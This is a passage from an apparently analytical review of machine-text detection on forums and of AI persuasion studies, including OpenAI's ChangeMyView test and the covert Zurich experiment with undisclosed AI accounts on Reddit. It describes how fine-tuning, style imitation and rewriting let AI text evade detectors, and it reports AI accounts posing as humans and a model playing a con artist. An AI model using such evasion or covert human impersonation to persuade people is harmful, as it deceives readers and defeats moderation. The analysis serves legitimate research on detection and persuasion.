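| 30 | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| 50 | 22% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 36% | 7% |

The machine-written reply about drying and oiling the pan is roughly 30 tokens long. At that length, Binoculars flagged machine-written texts only about three times as often as human-written ones.

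The false positives in the last column come from averaging over too few tokens. Human scores average out to about the same value at every length, but short texts scatter more widely around it, so more of them cross a fixed threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flags this share at length $n$:

$$1-\Phi\left(1.645\sqrt{n/200}\right),$$

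where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. The formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, not far from the measured 29%. Log-likelihood behaved differently because the opening words of any text are hard to predict, which makes short texts look more human. Its 200-token threshold flagged only 1% of the 10-token human texts.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length corrects the false positive rate, but short texts still give a detector little evidence to work with. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a trained classifier on Kazakh texts. At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts. Training on shorter texts and setting thresholds by length cut this to 1.3%, but the classifier then caught only 67.3% of 50-word machine texts.

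Short length hurts detection much less when the classifier was trained on the same kind of text from the same source. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a classifier trained and tested on academic writing scored 0.874 on 25-character snippets and 0.969 on 100-character snippets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moderators rarely have training examples that match the comments they check this closely.

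Informal writing isn't always harder to classify. Janga and Zhan found that Binoculars detected 41% of machine-written 50-token Amazon reviews but only 10–14% of news and encyclopedia passages when they used the same threshold for all three. It may also have wrongly flagged more human reviews, since one threshold can produce different false positive rates in different genres. Still, ordinary assistants are bad at sounding casual, which probably helps detectors identify their informal writing.

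### Recent tests on comments, tweets and reviews

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) contains the most relevant test on Reddit. Its researchers took 300 posts from before ChatGPT's release and had four models write a new body for each title and a reply to each post. They measured AUROC, which is equivalent to accuracy in a paired test. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.875–0.966 on posts. On comments it scored 0.794 for GPT-4o and between 0.55 and 0.67 for the other three models. Binoculars did better on comments:

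| Model that wrote the comments | AUROC | Estimated share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.939 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.850 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.768 | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.698 | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the AUROC, assuming that human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width. It shows that a detector with a decent AUROC can still be of little use to a moderator who wants few false accusations.

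The study excluded comments under 200 characters. Only about 27% of comments in its comparison communities were long enough. These communities were mostly hobby forums, including a real one about cast iron. The machine's reply about the pan has 130 characters, so it would not have been scored.

Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on tweets as a moderator would use them, without training them on the models that wrote the tweets. GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 91.2% when they came from ordinary Llama 3 8B. Binoculars, with its standard threshold, was right 57% and 74% of the time. GPTZero's accuracy fell to about 50% for every fine-tuned model. Given its accuracy with the ordinary models, it can't have flagged many human tweets, so it must have labelled nearly all the tweets from fine-tuned models as human.

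Commercial detectors did well on product reviews. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared 200 Amazon reviews, averaging about 80 words, with imitations by four models:

| Detector | Human reviews flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
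| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

These rates slightly overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre after seeing the results. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.999 for résumés, and a moderator wouldn't know in advance where to set it. Pangram's performance largely held up on passages under 50 words, but Jabarian and Imas judged the other two detectors unsuitable for passages that short.

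Detectors did even better in tests with newer models, though mostly on longer text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, including 50 Reddit posts, or on 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The human texts came from a public benchmark, so the companies could have trained their detectors on them. In Epoch AI's test, which used passages of about 500 words, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of plain output from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they missed 10–18% when the models had five samples of an author's writing to imitate.

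*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of a low false positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022 as machine-written, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages. Results for older detectors are now mainly of historical interest. These detectors include a classifier trained on text from 34 language models, which OpenAI released in 2023 and then withdrew.

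### What a single flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the comments it flags if machines wrote only a few of them. Suppose a forum receives 1,000,000 comments and machines wrote 2%, or 20,000. A detector that catches 90% of these flags 18,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 human comments, that adds 9,800 false flags, so only about 65% of its flags are right. In general, with a base rate *b*, a share *t* of machine comments caught and a false positive rate *f*,

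$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}.$$

Applying rates from the tests to the same forum gives very different results:

| Detector and text | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Pangram, 80-word reviews | 19,900 | 4,900 | 80% |
| GPTZero, 80-word reviews | 19,400 | 23,300 | 45% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 4,300 | 49,000 | 8% |

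If Pangram wrongly flagged comments as rarely as it did old web pages, it would raise only about 100 false flags, and about 99% of its flags would be correct. A few hundred reviews are too few to show whether it does, because a single mistake among 200 is already an error rate of 0.5%.

The base rate is also uncertain. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT with a strict threshold on Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million. In r/politics, the monthly share of flagged comments never exceeded 1.28%. It peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers, where it was high throughout the period, including the eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of those flags were probably false. If the true base rate were 0.1%, only 8% of the comments flagged by the example detector would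 be machine-written.

A forum can estimate the change in its share of machine text without accusing anyone. The Reddit researchers averaged detector scores over whole communities. If machine posts score *S* points above human ones, a rise of δ in the average means the machine share has grown by δ/*S*. By 2024–25, the average for posts in advice communities had risen by 0.053 points relative to the comparison communities. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 points above human ones, so this implies that the machine share grew by about 2 percentage points. The researchers found no such rise in comments, but noted that both detectors would have missed replies by the least detectable models.

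### Judging a whole account

A detector that misses most machine comments can still be useful for identifying machine-run accounts. Suppose it flags each machine comment 10% of the time and each human one 0.1% of the time. If the flags are independent, an account with 20 comments has an 88% chance of getting at least one flag if a machine runs it (1 − 0.9²⁰) and a 2% chance if a person does (1 − 0.999²⁰).

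If only 200 of 10,000 such accounts were machine-run, the detector would flag about 176 of them and 194 human accounts, so more than half of the flagged accounts would still be human. Requiring two flags per account would leave about 122 machine accounts and 2 human ones. The number of flags required would also have to depend on how much someone posts, because a person with 1,000 comments has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

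The independence assumption fails when a detector repeatedly flags the same person by mistake. Suppose the 0.1% average comes entirely from one person in 100, whose plain, correct style triggers a flag 10% of the time, while nobody else is ever flagged. Fewer innocent people would be flagged at all, about 86 instead of 194. But about 60 would receive two or more flags, compared with 2 under independence, and a third of the accounts that break the two-flag rule would belong to people. Checking more comments from these people would tend to produce more false flags, which would make the case against them seem stronger.

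Some evidence suggests that false flags depend on the writer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old detector, trained on GPT-2's output, on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The difference is small, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some posts really were AI-written. Janga and Zhan found a larger difference between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the same log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of news stories, so it could repeatedly flag someone who always writes in an encyclopedic style.

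The missed comments may also come mostly from certain models. If the detector's 10% detection rate comes from catching every comment from one model in ten and none from the others, it will find 10% of the machine-run accounts, however many comments it checks.

### Will detection keep getting harder?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that reliable detection must become harder as language models improve. Besides the ceiling on AUROC, the total variation distance (TV) limits how many machine texts any detector can catch at a given false positive rate:

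$$\text{share caught}\leq \text{false positive rate}+\mathrm{TV}.$$

A detector can catch 90% of machine comments while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human comments is at least 0.89. If better models write more like people, TV falls, and no detector can achieve those rates once TV drops below 0.89.

Although the inequality is proven, the claim that total variation distance (TV) falls as models improve is an assumption. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it by showing that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human web text. To make the distance feasible to estimate, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared short sequences of groups. This discards nearly all the information a reader or detector would use, so the result is weak evidence about whether modern chatbots are getting harder to detect.

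*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies that a detector often has more than one text, for example when it checks a whole Twitter account. If the distance for one text is δ, the number of independent texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/δ². If a model halves the distance, the detector needs about four times as many texts.

In one of Chakraborty's experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 0.81, so something else about the setup probably helped.

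The two results are compatible, because one limits what a detector can do with a fixed amount of text and the other gives the amount of extra text it needs. In practice, detection depends on whether that much text exists. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens of continuous text to catch 80% of machine passages while flagging 5% of human ones. Their figures for 10-token texts imply that it would need about 600 independent comments of that length, or 6,000 tokens, to do the same. Many short comments are therefore much less useful for detection than one long text with the same number of words. Collecting more text also requires knowing which comments came from the same source.

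So far, chatbots have not become harder to detect simply by getting better. Commercial detectors caught nearly everything that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from plain requests, probably because the models were trained as assistants. Sadasivan's argument applies better to models trained to imitate people, and the results on tweets from fine-tuned models support it in that case. Deliberate rewriting also lowers detection rates, and most of the rates above come from text that nobody had tried to disguise.

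### Detecting persuasion instead of authorship

Some programs look for persuasion in a text, regardless of who wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion is harder to detect when a machine wrote it. Their benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. Four models produced them from human-written news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and arguments from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The models paraphrased each persuasive text, made its persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary.

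Four language models then classified texts as persuasive or not. Their average F1 score on English texts was 0.7% lower for paraphrases than for the human originals and 20.4% lower for subtle rewrites. It was 5.3% higher for intensified rewrites and 9.8% higher for new texts. The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. The models were not asked to identify machine-written text, so these results don't show whether they could.

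The drop for subtle rewrites may have occurred because the persuasion was harder to spot or because there was less of it. Trained annotators found that nearly all of a sample of the generated texts met the study's criteria for persuasion, which favours the first explanation. But Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind.

The r/ChangeMyView results are especially weak. Half of the texts in each test counted as persuasive, so a program that labeled every text persuasive would get an F1 score of 0.667. The four classifiers scored between 0.623 and 0.667 on the human arguments from that forum. They may have struggled because nearly every reply there tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds.

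Modzelewski and colleagues compared 1,500 human texts with their machine versions on 196 features of language. The machine texts generally used more varied content words, repeated themselves less and contained fewer function words such as "the" and "of". Intensified rewrites used more comparatives and superlatives, and subtle ones used "might" more often.

They measured each gap with *Cohen's d*, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For new texts by GPT-4.1 Mini, *d* for the variety of content words was 1.41. If the differences follow a bell curve, the machine text had the higher value in about 92% of pairs. That is a strong clue, but it probably reflects how the model writes in general rather than how it persuades.

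Vocabulary variety may not work the same way as a clue on social media. Dawkins and colleagues found that tweets by ordinary models had a less varied vocabulary than human tweets. Those models also wrote longer tweets, and longer texts repeat more words, so a varied vocabulary could suggest machine writing in an article but human writing in a tweet.

### Comments that people write with AI help

Every rate so far depends on labeling each text as written by either a person or a machine, but many comments fit neither label. Someone might write a reply in Polish and have a chatbot translate it, ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, or take an argument from a chatbot and put it in their own words. Janga and Zhan's guaranteed false positive rate doesn't cover such texts.

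Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as "mixed", and researchers must decide whether to count that as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Very few received an "AI" label, but the false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use. For GPTZero, also accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. In Epoch AI's test of style imitations written entirely by a machine, Pangram missed 10.1% if "mixed" counted as a miss and 6.1% if it counted as a detection.

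Detectors also disagree about real articles, where researchers have no record of how the author worked. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. Even with GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, the two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Either detector could be wrong, or the articles could contain both human and AI writing.

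Jabarian and Imas argue that institutions should decide which stages of AI help they object to. They suggest that a school could set a very low limit on false positives, so that light AI editing would rarely trigger a flag, and accept that it would miss more of the essays written entirely by machine.

A forum worried about persuasion may be wrong to measure how much of a comment's wording came from a machine. The person who inherited their nan's pan might ask a chatbot to tidy up their reply, and a detector could flag it even though the experience and opinion are real. A company selling non-stick pans could pay people to pose as ordinary customers and put a chatbot's arguments in their own words. A detector would probably pass those replies, although they would badly mislead readers about who was speaking.

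## OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and the persuasive value of seeming human

The subreddit r/ChangeMyView records whether a reply changed someone's mind, which most forums don't. Users post an opinion with their reasons, for example that guests should take their shoes off by default, and other people try to talk them out of it. The original poster awards a *delta* (Δ) to any reply that changes their view, whether it wins a small concession or a complete reversal. Researchers have studied these records for about a decade, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had built a persuasion test from them.

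### How the test produces a percentile

OpenAI (2024) describes the method in its o1 system card, a document that reports safety tests. The company collected posts from the forum along with human replies, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Human raters read a post with one reply, written by either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

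The final score is the chance that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. OpenAI reads this as a percentile, so a model that wins 85% of these comparisons is at roughly the 85th percentile of humans. GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all scored about 80–90%. OpenAI (2025) later reported the same range for o3-mini, GPT-4o and o1 in the o3-mini system card. None of the models scored above the 95th percentile, where OpenAI put clearly superhuman persuasion, and the company rated both o1 and o3-mini as a medium persuasion risk.

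The percentile ranks replies, so a score at the 85th percentile doesn't mean the model out-argued 85% of the forum's users. Some users write far more replies than others, and even a good debater writes some weak ones. The percentile also ignores the size of the difference. If every human reply scored 3 and every model reply scored 4, the model would win every comparison by one point.

Ties also complicate the score. Suppose raters give human and model replies the same spread of scores: 10% get a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. A random model reply then ties with a random human reply 26% of the time and scores higher only 37% of the time. An equally persuasive model would therefore be at the 37th percentile if ties count as losses, and at the 50th if they count as half a win. OpenAI's definition, "rated as more persuasive than", suggests that ties count as losses.

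Either way, 80–90% is a large lead, so it is puzzling that the system cards' summaries describe the arguments of o1 and o3-mini as "similarly persuasive" to human ones. A similarly persuasive model would win about half of the comparisons, or fewer under the strict count.

A model can't be much more persuasive than the people it is compared with and also be indistinguishable from them, so a lead that large means the models' replies did not pass as human in the strict sense. A judge shown one human and one model reply could always guess that the more persuasive one came from the machine. If the judge's ratings matched those of OpenAI's raters, the guess would be right 80–90% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.37 between the two sets of replies. Real readers might never think of using this rule.

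### What the raters could not tell OpenAI

OpenAI never asked the raters whether a reply seemed human, so the test doesn't directly measure whether replies pass as human. It also measures persuasion only indirectly, because the raters guessed how persuasive a reply would be to someone else, whereas people award a delta when a reply changes their own view. A rater who already agrees that guests should keep their shoes on can give a high score to a reply that wouldn't change the original poster's mind.

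The strength of the human baseline is also uncertain. OpenAI describes it as existing "persuasive human responses" but doesn't explain how it selected them. Beating them 80–90% of the time would be much more impressive if they had all won deltas than if they were ordinary replies. In one collection of political and social discussions from the forum, only 7,254 of 864,890 comments, or fewer than 1 in 100, had helped to win a delta. Many of the others were just back-and-forth, but a comment drawn at random would still be a weak baseline.

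A second test in the same system cards included no human writing. Raters saw two short political messages by different models and chose the one they would find more persuasive on social media. o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o in December 2024 and 53.3% in January 2025. OpenAI used the latest version of GPT-4o each time, so the opponent may have changed, but the reversal is a good reason to ignore small differences between models on such tests.

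### Replies that had won a delta

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026; first released in 2025), the source of the delta count above, compared AI replies with stronger human ones. Dönmez and Falenska gave language models old posts from r/ChangeMyView and told them they had one chance to change the poster's view. For 100 posts, they showed crowdworkers a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo next to a human reply that had won a delta, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's mind. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the model's reply in 83 cases.

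With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the preference is clear. It is also striking because GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the researchers generated the replies in December 2024. The crowdworkers chose the model's reply over one that had demonstrably worked, but nobody knows whether the model's reply would have worked, since the original posters never saw it.

The rest of the study gives some reason to doubt it. Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to look for nine social signals in each comment, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or pointing to something in common. Human comments that won deltas were more likely to share knowledge or express similarity than either other human comments or the models' replies. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the study's title. The 100 pairs weren't typical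 in this respect, because the researchers chose them so that half of the model's replies both shared knowledge and expressed trust. But crowdworkers favoured the model about as strongly whichever of these signals the two replies contained. They don't seem to have given much weight to knowledge, one of the signals most closely linked to real changes of mind.

The raters may have been choosing the reply they agreed with. Most of them agreed with the model's reply in 92 cases and with the human one in 66. In 42 cases they agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of these they also picked that reply as the more persuasive. But agreement can't fully explain their preference for the model, because they still tended to favour it when they agreed with both replies or with neither.

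The human replies had some disadvantages. A delta sometimes comes after a long exchange, and Dönmez and Falenska counted all of the winner's earlier comments in that exchange as winning ones. A crowdworker might therefore have seen only part of the argument that changed the poster's view. The researchers also picked the pairs so that half of the human replies expressed trust, which is unusual among comments that win deltas.

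The model's reassuring opening could help it in this test but hurt it in a test of whether its writing passes as human. Readers of generated Reddit threads named excessive politeness and too much agreement among the signs of machine writing. A crowdworker who isn't thinking about AI may instead take the opening as a sign that the writer is considerate.

### OpenAI drops the test

OpenAI (2025) left the ChangeMyView test out of the system card for GPT-4.5, which it released that February. The persuasion section kept only two simulated games from the earlier cards, both with GPT-4o as the target. In one, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told it has $100. GPT-4.5 succeeded in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars. In the other, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o working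 out what the word is. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time.

OpenAI added that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It argued that the real-world danger depends on how persuasive the text is, but also on how people personalise it, how widely they distribute it and how often the same person sees it. This is a fair criticism of the ChangeMyView test, which scored single replies to strangers. It applies equally to the two games, which don't involve a human target.

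Two months later, the company changed the policy behind the tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how it handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under the first version, persuasion was one of four risk categories, and OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any of them after safeguards. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories and no longer includes persuasion among them. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

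Some critics objected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the new list of risks for further research, and that similar frameworks at other companies also lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue or one for its usage rules.

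Usage rules and investigations can limit what people do with a model, but they are a poor substitute for testing it. Investigations find out what people have already tried, so they can't show before release whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one or whether its replies would pass as human on a forum. The old test couldn't show whether replies would pass as human either, but it did give outsiders a number they could compare across models.

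### Language models as judges of persuasion

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o the target of its games. This works only if models respond to arguments roughly as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) checked this assumption against real deltas in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*

They took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post directly, but only one had won a delta. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read one reply at a time while playing the original poster, and decided whether it had changed their view. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

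$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model and the original poster agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Because exactly half of the replies had won a delta, $p_e$ is 0.5 no matter how often the model answers yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which means it was right about 59% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079 and was right about 54% of the time.

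The models' answers also depended on the role they were given. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the original poster, but only about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Someone using it to measure how persuasive a new model is could get very different results depending on which role they chose.

Models and people both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But original posters were more likely to reward a reply that brought in material missing from their post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to it. The models also seemed to give less weight to purely emotional appeals, which won deltas 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. That gap is uncertain because such replies made up 1% of the data, or around 60 replies.

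A kappa of 0.178 may make the models look worse than they are. The decision to award a delta depends on one person's beliefs, mood and patience, and the poster might not have read the losing reply. A human stranger might do little better than 59%. Giving the same pairs to people would test this and provide a useful check on OpenAI's human raters. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the original posters, so their mistakes were not purely random. Adding more models to a panel of judges would repeat many of them.

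### Persuading people without passing

None of these tests varied whether a text seemed human. Separate experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much it matters.

One of the first tests came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in its 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. Researchers had GPT-3 write short messages about sanctions on China and withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, and people chose which ones to use. After survey respondents read five of the messages on China, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. Few had opposed them to begin with, so the change was smaller than "doubled" suggests, and it reflects the work of human editors as well as GPT-3. But the survey measured respondents' own views on the policy, rather than their ratings of how someone else would likely react.

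CSET also concluded that GPT-3's writing blended in so well that defenders should look for fake accounts instead of trying to work out who wrote each message. That may be good advice, but the change in respondents' opinions isn't evidence for it, because the messages could have persuaded them just as much if they had known that a machine wrote them.

Later experiments with labels tested something close to that. Gallegos and colleagues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that arguments for a policy can persuade people who know that they come from an AI. Their results don't show whether the same is true on a forum. Gallegos's readers compared an expert AI with a human policy expert, and both sound authoritative. On r/ChangeMyView, the comparison is between a machine and an ordinary person with nothing obvious to gain.

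Hackenburg and colleagues, in their June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute and its academic partners, compared AI with people who really were human. The persuaders argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group moved their partners' views, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved them:

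| Human persuaders | Shift in views, 100-point scale | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

If being human gave the persuaders an advantage, it was too small to make up for whatever the AI did better. The same was true in a separate experiment, in which canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over several years. Claude raised about 15 pence more per person. Both donors and non-donors also tended to rate Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

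The number of checkable claims explained most of the AI's lead in the policy conversations. After the researchers adjusted for it, AI and human persuaders differed by only about a point, which wasn't significant. A large persuasive advantage from being human is therefore unlikely. The result doesn't rule out a small one, because the persuaders also differed in other ways and the researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each made.

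The slowed-down AI, which seemed more human but persuaded less, comes closer to a test of seeming human, but it also made far fewer claims. Partners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. If seeming more human helped, the loss of information outweighed the benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change how human the AI seemed while keeping its arguments the same.

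Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Chen and colleagues cite several other experiments with similar conclusions, including a 2025 study by Salvi and others of debates with GPT-4, as evidence that arguments written by models can match or beat human ones, especially when the model tailors them to the reader. Tailoring is another way to persuade that doesn't require passing as human.

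Measuring how much seeming human adds to persuasion requires an experiment that assigns people's beliefs about their opponent at random, for example by labeling the opponent as human or AI. If researchers instead ask people after a debate whether their opponent was an AI, and compare those who said yes with those who said no, they can't tell whether the belief affected the agreement or the agreement affected the belief. People who think they are arguing with a machine might give way more easily because they have no pride at stake, but people who have just lost an argument might also prefer to believe that a machine beat them.

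### How readers picture the writer

Most forum readers form an impression of the person behind a reply without asking whether a machine wrote it, and an AI can change that impression. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs about political questions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

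Readers rated the paragraphs without any mention of AI, so they presumably thought of each author as a person. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. They were also more likely to think that the assisted writers were well educated, well paid and native speakers of English.

Two further experiments in June 2026 tested whether this had any practical effect. In the first, 802 readers each had 20 pence per round and could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive triple that amount and could choose how much to return, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the second, 7,996 readers gave their views on a policy before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further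 than the human ones.

Both advantages depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer:

| Change in readers' impression | Extra money sent | Extra shift in views |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.58 pence | No significant difference |
| Large | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts how people see the writer, but their design can't rule out a simpler explanation. AI changed readers' impression of the writer most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the "large change" group probably contained many poor human paragraphs. A good paragraph would be more persuasive than the poor one it replaced, whatever readers thought of the author. A fairer comparison would first match the human paragraphs for quality.

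Polished, informative writing earned more trust here, whereas in the Turing tests, slang, mistakes and gaps in knowledge made a witness seem human. Interrogators in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine, so they may treat polish as a warning sign, while readers who have no reason to think of AI may take it as a sign of education. A fluent reply could therefore lose some of its appeal on a forum whose users have started to suspect bots, but none of these experiments measured that.

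### When it might matter who wrote a reply

The experiments on persuasion mostly used arguments whose merit doesn't depend on who makes them. A claim about the cost of a policy, for example, is just as true when a machine makes it. Many forum replies depend more on who is speaking. In the discussion of cast iron, anyone can try the advice to dry the pan over low heat. The reply about the nan's pan instead offers evidence that one pan has lasted for decades in somebody's kitchen. If a machine invented the nan, the reply no longer provides that evidence, however well it is written.

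Passing as human should therefore matter more when a writer describes personal experience than when they make a general argument. In the UK study, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is only limited evidence against the idea, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the subject was national policy, on which a stranger's story is weak evidence. A story could count for much more when the question is whether a pan lasts, or what it is like to live with an illness.

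The number of apparent opponents could also matter. Someone who reads ten replies from what look like ten different people may conclude that their opinion is unusual. That impression depends entirely on readers believing that the accounts belong to different humans. The experiments here didn't test for it, because each used one persuader or one writer at a time.

A direct test would show people the same replies and randomly vary only what they are told about the author. Half of the replies would argue from general facts and half from first-hand experience. Readers would state their view before and after reading, and some of those told nothing about the author would also guess who wrote the reply. If seeming human matters mainly for replies based on personal experience, revealing that a machine wrote them would make those replies much less persuasive but barely affect the factual ones. The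 best participants would be people whose own opinions the replies challenge, like the original posters on r/ChangeMyView, where researchers have already run undisclosed AI accounts without asking the posters first.

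## The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView and counted the deltas the accounts won, which posters award to replies that change their views. OpenAI's raters had guessed how persuasive a reply would be to someone else, whereas the original posters here judged whether their own views had changed. Nobody had told the posters they were in an experiment, and the researchers never asked whether they thought a person had written the replies.

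### Three kinds of AI reply

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third condition used a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would match the community's style and unwritten norms.

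For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content before an account posted it. The tournament presumably rewarded persuasiveness, so the third condition was the only one in which the researchers tried to match the forum's writing.

Sources disagree about the size of the experiment. The draft covers 1,061 posts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators later released. PC Gamer reports more than 1,700 in *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. Jaidka and Ahmed mention 34 accounts in their introduction and 33 in their description of the data, perhaps because one account has no comments in the archive.

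### How many deltas the accounts won

The draft compares the AI replies with people's direct replies to posts. A direct reply counts as successful if the discussion below it produced a delta at any point. The draft also ranks each condition among individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The "experts" among them had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

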